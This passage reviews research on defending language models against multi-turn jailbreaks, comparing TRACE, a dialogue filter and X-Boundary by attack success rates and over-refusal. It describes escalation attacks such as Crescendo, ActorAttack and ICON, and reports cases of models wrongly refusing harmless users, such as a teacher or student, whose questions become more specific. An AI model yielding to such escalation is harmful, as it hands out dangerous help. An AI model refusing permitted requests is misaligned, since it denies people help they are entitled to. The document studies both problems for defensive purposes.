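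None of this shows that a model becomes committed by what it writes in its own trace. Every test used a single message, and the first-person wording changed the prompt before the model had written anything. That wording may have made the request look like a task already approved, or like an instruction from someone other than an ordinary user. A test of commitment would keep the prompt the same, add or remove a promise to help at the start of the trace, and let the model continue.

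### Whether noticing the trajectory causes refusal

None of these studies establishes that a model refuses because it has detected where a conversation is heading. Fu and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning but not its content, while Cisco and Young compared success rates without analysing the reasoning traces. A causal test would have to change the trace's content about where the conversation is heading and keep everything else the same. This is feasible with open models, where an experimenter can edit a trace and have the model continue from it.

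Suppose that 1,000 gradual conversations end with the same target request. In 300 of them, the model mentions the trajectory in its reasoning trace and refuses 90% of the time. In the other 700, it doesn't mention the trajectory and refuses 40% of the time. The 50-point difference would not by itself show that noticing the trajectory leads to more refusals, because the 300 conversations may have been more blatant, and the model might have refused most of them anyway.

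The experimenter could delete the mention from those 300 traces and let the model write the rest. If refusals fell from 90% to about 40%, the mention was probably necessary. If they fell only to 85%, something else was causing most of them. The experimenter would have to check that the model hadn't repeated the observation a few lines later. They would also have to delete a neutral sentence of similar length from other copies of the traces, in case any edit disrupts the reasoning.

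Adding a mention to the other 700 traces would be less informative. A sentence stating that the user is heading towards something harmful is close to an instruction to refuse, so a rise in refusals would show the effect such a sentence can have, not what the model does without it. Adding the same sentence to harmless conversations would be a useful check, because if the model refused those as well, it would be following the sentence regardless of the conversation.

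Some services remove a model's earlier reasoning traces from the context before its next reply. A model that grew suspicious at the second turn would then have no record of its suspicion at the fifth, unless it had told the user. Running the same conversations with the earlier traces kept and removed would show whether early suspicion protects a model later. If it does, the per-turn yielding rate should fall after the first mention of the trajectory when the traces are kept, and fall less when they are removed.

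## Training models to track where a conversation is heading

Developers can train a model to assess where the conversation is heading before every answer, rather than rely on a reasoning model to notice. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to do this. The average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks fell from 74.9% to 14.5%, and the model stayed about as willing as before to answer harmless single questions on sensitive topics. The paper did not measure how often the model refuses harmless users over several turns, when their questions become more specific and may start to look like an attack.

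### The assessment

At each turn, the trained model reads the whole conversation and writes an assessment that the user doesn't see. The model starts by listing any of eleven signs of manipulation it finds. One is gradual escalation, which the researchers link to Freedman and Fraser's foot-in-the-door experiments. They define it as the user's requests narrowing towards something harmful, whether or not the model has complied. Other signs include claims of authority, emotional pressure and using the model's earlier answers or refusals as leverage.

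The model then makes the strongest case that the user's intent is benign and the strongest case that it is adversarial, and rates how plausible each case is from 1 to 10. The ratings are independent, so both can be 5 or 6 when the evidence is unclear. Finally, the model gives an overall risk score, which determines how it should answer.

| Risk score | Meaning | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless | Answer fully |
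| 2 | Sensitive but harmless | Answer fully |
| 3 | Heading towards harm, but the latest message has a safe answer | Answer in general terms |
| 4 | Disguised request for something harmful | Decline |
| 5 | Openly harmful | Decline |

The instructions give two tests for the risk score rather than a formula for combining the two readings. The score is at least 3 if the messages together reveal a harmful direction that no single message would. It rises to 4 if a natural, helpful answer to the latest message would be harmful.

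### Four questions about plagiarism software

Here is an invented conversation in which each message is acceptable on its own. The scores are also invented, but they follow the instructions and the researchers' published examples.

| User's message | Benign reading | Adversarial reading | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does plagiarism software work? | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Why does it sometimes miss copied work? | 9 | 2 | 1 |
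| What kinds of rewording does it miss most often? | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| How much of a paragraph would have to change before it passed? | 6 | 5 | 3 |

Either a teacher choosing software for a school or a student planning to hand in copied work could send all four messages. For the last message, a risk score of 2 would be as easy to defend as a 3. The teacher gets a full answer if the score is 2, but a 3 gets her only a general explanation that may leave out the detail she needs to compare products.

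If she explains that she is a teacher, the benign score might rise to 8. But the instructions also list an academic purpose as a sign of manipulation when it makes a suspicious request look acceptable and the information would be just as useful to someone with bad intentions. Her last question arguably fits that description, so her honest explanation could count against her.

### How the model learned to write it

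Miah and colleagues collected 4,000 attack conversations from five automated methods and 2,400 harmless conversations on non-sensitive topics. They also made 600 harmless conversations on sensitive topics by taking innocent questions that sound dangerous and generating up to three earlier exchanges that gradually lead to each one. They cut each conversation at every user message, so a conversation with six user messages gave six training examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the model assessment for each example.

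In the first stage of training, the model learned to reproduce these assessments and the answers that followed them. In the second, it made eight attempts at each example and received a reward for each attempt. Half of the reward was for consistent behaviour, mainly whether the answer suited the action Claude had chosen. 30% was for matching Claude's risk score, and 20% was for finding the same signs of manipulation.

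The penalty for scoring the risk one point too low was twice the penalty for scoring it one point too high, which favoured suspicion. To counter this, refusing a request that Claude had marked as harmless carried the same penalty as giving a harmful answer to it.

The model therefore learned Claude's standard for what looks suspicious. Two people labelled 200 of the examples and agreed with each other on the action more closely (0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement) than either agreed with Claude's labels (0.82 and 0.81).

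### Results against seven attacks

The researchers tested the model on 120 harmful requests kept out of training. They compared it with six other defences. The best of these was STAIR, which trains a model to reason about safety, but only on single messages. These are the attack success rates.

| Attack | Used in TRACE's training | No defence | STAIR | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | Yes | 90.8% | 44.2% | 20.8% |
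| Crescendo | Yes | 74.2% | 10.0% | 14.2% |
| ActorAttack | Yes | 45.0% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| Chain of Attack | Yes | 98.3% | 42.5% | 21.7% |
| ICON | Yes | 86.7% | 69.2% | 1.7% |
| Foot-in-the-door | No | 80.8% | 24.2% | 20.0% |
| AMA | No | 48.3% | 20.0% | 19.2% |

ActorAttack approaches the target through related people or things, ICON hides the request in a forged document, and AMA works by analogy. Each attack kept its own scoring method, so the foot-in-the-door rates probably include many partial answers, as they did in MT-JailBench.

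The same training on another small model, Qwen3-8B, cut the average from 77.0% to 13.8%. The Llama model's scores fell by less than 2 points on four standard tests of general ability and rose by 6.7 on a fifth. The assessment makes each answer slower and more expensive, adding an average of 251 tokens per turn in harmless conversations and 521 under attack.

The researchers tested for over-refusal with two sets of harmless single messages that look risky, PHTest and XSTest. The trained model fully answered 93.0% of PHTest and 93.6% of XSTest, almost the same as the original model. STAIR answered only 44.1% and 62.0%, so some of its resistance to attacks may come from refusing anything that sounds sensitive.

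### Whether the assessment is what helps

None of the experiments trained the same model on the same conversations to answer without first writing an assessment, which would have isolated the assessment's effect. Two other defences trained Llama on multi-turn attacks without any written assessment, and attacks on them succeeded 37.5% and 44.4% of the time on average. But they used different training conversations, so the assessment may not explain the gap.

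After the first stage, the model wrote an assessment before every answer, but attacks still succeeded 29.0% of the time. The second stage halved that rate, perhaps by making the assessments more accurate or by making the answers follow them more closely.

Miah and colleagues' one ablation also raises doubts about their explanation for the low over-refusal. They argue that comparing a benign reading with an adversarial one stops the model from refusing every borderline request. In the ablation, they kept both readings but simplified the reward for the answer and left the harmless conversations on sensitive topics out of the second stage. X-Teaming then succeeded only 0.8% of the time, but refusals on PHTest rose from 7.0% to 36.7%. The two readings evidently didn't prevent over-refusal without the original reward and the harmless conversations. They changed both at once, so the result doesn't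 show which mattered more.

Models can also be trained to resist these attacks without a written assessment. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an unrelated method, also called TRACE, that adjusts how much each token of a safe reply counts in training. In all 35 combinations of model and attack, it had the lowest attack success rate of the methods compared. The two studies' tests differ too much to show which method works better.

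### Following the trajectory or recognising the style

TRACE lost much of its advantage over STAIR on attacks that it wasn't trained on. On the five methods used in training, attacks succeeded 12.5% of the time against TRACE and 35.2% against STAIR. On the two new ones, the averages were 19.6% and 22.1%, a difference of 6 successes in 240 tests. TRACE was still a much better defence overall, because it roughly matched STAIR on the new attacks while answering more than twice as many of the harmless PHTest questions.

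Even the two new attacks had something in common with the training data. Qwen3-32B wrote the attacking messages in the tests, and it was also the attacker in two of the three model pairs that produced the training conversations. A model could learn to recognise how Qwen writes when it is building up to a harmful request. The foot-in-the-door method also escalates much like Crescendo, which was in the training set.

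The ICON results also suggest that style matters. The first stage of training alone cut the attack's success rate from 86.7% to 2.5%, while the other four familiar attacks still succeeded 18% to 41% of the time. A forged document is probably easier to recognise than a gradual change of subject.

Training also helped against single-message attacks, where there is no trajectory to follow. With three attempts per request, the attack success rate on the Llama model fell from 67.5% to 11.7%. At least some of the improvement must therefore come from handling individual messages differently.

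The model found more signs of manipulation as attacks went on, flagging at least one in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns. It flagged almost none at any point in harmless conversations. Miah and colleagues conclude that the model reacts to manipulation rather than to sensitive topics. But if the harmless conversations resembled the 2,400 used in training, few touched on anything sensitive, so they were a weak test of this conclusion.

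A simple check would be to send only the last message of each attack. If the model refused just as often, it wouldn't be relying on the trajectory. A harder test would keep an attack's opening turns and writing style but end with a harmless request. A model that had learned only the style would refuse that too.

### A filter that follows the user's messages

Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, track the conversation from outside the model. They call this steering, but it leaves the model unchanged and blocks risky messages before they reach it. The idea comes from control theory, where engineers try to keep a machine in states from which it can't drift into danger.

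The filter turns each user message into a list of numbers, u, that represents its meaning. A small neural network combines this with a running summary of the conversation, x:

xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ).

A second network predicts how a judge model would score the reply from 1 to 5, where only 5 counts as unsafe. The filter calculates

h = p(unsafe) − p(most likely safe score)

and blocks the message if h + η is zero or more. A larger η makes the filter stricter. The researchers prove that a conversation stays safe under certain conditions, but the proof assumes that the predictions are correct, so it guarantees little in practice.

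The running summary depends only on the user's messages. The model's replies helped train the networks, but the filter doesn't use them when it follows a new conversation. It therefore knows nothing directly about whether the model has complied so far, and it still blocked many attacks. With the filter, Crescendo's success rate fell from 35.0% to 15.0% on GPT-5 and from 37.0% to 30.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. ActorAttack's fell further, from 35.5% to 4.0% and from 54.0% to 11.0%. (Both models date from 2025.)

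At the strict setting, the filter also blocked many exam questions. GPT-4o's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 87.0% to 62.7%. The researchers counted every blocked question as wrong, so the filter must have blocked about 28% of the questions that GPT-4o would have answered correctly. They attribute the blocking to questions on unfamiliar subjects arriving without any earlier conversation. The looser setting (η = 0) lowered the MMLU score by only 2 points, but Crescendo still succeeded 48.5% of the time, compared with 56.5% without the filter.

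When Miah and colleagues tested the filter at this looser setting, it cut ICON's success rate from 86.7% to 7.5% but left X-Teaming's at 85.8%. The strict setting would presumably have stopped more attacks but also blocked more harmless questions.

### A sharper boundary inside the model

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, changed the model's internal representations. Their method extends circuit breakers, which they found also disturbed harmless replies on subjects close to harmful ones, because the model represented the two kinds of reply in similar ways. They added a term to the training that minimises

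max(0, cos(r_refusal, r_borderline)),

where r_refusal represents a refusal of a harmful request and r_borderline represents a helpful answer to a harmless question that sounds risky. This pushes the two towards right angles, so the model is less likely to confuse them.

With the sharper boundary, ActorAttack's success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, fell from 58.5% to 16.5%, the same as with circuit breakers. The model refused 28.7% of harmless PHTest questions, compared with 52.0% with circuit breakers and 13.7% with neither. The sharper boundary therefore avoided most of the refusals that circuit breakers added, but the model still refused harmless questions about twice as often as the original.

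Lu and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-7B on multi-turn attacks made it more likely to refuse even single questions, and that undoing this took separate training. They first trained the model on single-message attacks and then added multi-turn ones. ActorAttack's success rate dropped from 63.0% to 15.5%, but refusals on PHTest rose from 14.7% to 43.7%. Adding harmless borderline examples and the new term brought refusals back down to 15.0%, while ActorAttack's success rate rose only to 17.5%.

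The borderline examples alone helped much less on hand-written test questions than on machine-written ones. The researchers suggest this is because a language model also wrote the examples. TRACE's 600 harmless conversations on sensitive topics may have the same limitation, since a language model wrote them too.

### Harmless users whose questions become more specific

All three studies test over-refusal with single messages. Some of these messages come from people an overcautious model might refuse. In one PHTest prompt, a composer wants music for an erotic film. STAIR refused and TRACE helped. But none of the studies measured refusals when a student, clinician or novelist asks a series of increasingly specific questions. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that an overly strict filter could restrict legitimate research, education and creative work.

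An example from the TRACE paper shows the risk. A user begins with a school project on household products and, over four messages, moves to asking for a playful advertisement aimed at children. The model wrote that a marketing student could plausibly ask this, but it scored the benign reading 4 and the adversarial reading 7, and declined. The attacker's hidden goal was harmful, so the defence worked, but a real student who sent the same four messages would probably get the same refusal.

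Even a model with a low error rate could refuse many more harmless conversations than attacks. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 conversations on sensitive subjects are attacks, and that a model refuses 85% of the attacks and 2% of the harmless conversations. It would refuse 85 attacks and 1,998 harmless conversations, so about 96% of its refusals would be mistakes.

A wrongly refused user may also have trouble getting the model to help afterwards. TRACE instructs the model to treat repeated rewording of a refused request as strong evidence of bad intent, but people with innocent questions reword them too. Zheng and colleagues argue that when a harmless user's first message looks malicious, the model should revise its assessment instead of continuing to refuse. In their tests, users who only pushed back got less useful replies, with no gain in safety.

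Measuring this drawback would require harmless conversations that develop much as attacks do. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) builds some, with instructions to make them technically detailed and spread over many steps without reaching a harmful result. The TRACE researchers could also have held out some of their 600 harmless conversations for testing. Real conversations with clinicians or novelists would be better still, since a language model may imitate their questions inaccurately.

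Some newer defences give a model options besides answering or refusing. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026), a separate monitor can have the assistant ask about the user's purpose, limit what it includes in a reply, or, as the strongest option, refuse. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess intent and commit to a decision before answering, and one version can redirect the user instead of refusing.

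Another option is to track what the model has already disclosed. *THRD* (2026), which needs no training, checks replies after the model has sent them and uses the result when deciding how to treat the next message. An answer that revealed too much then becomes a reason for more caution, the opposite of a commitment effect. *One Turn Too Late* looks for the first turn at which the next reply would give the user enough to cause harm. A novelist could then ask about a crime in some detail without proving her intentions, as long as the answers together didn't amount to usable instructions.
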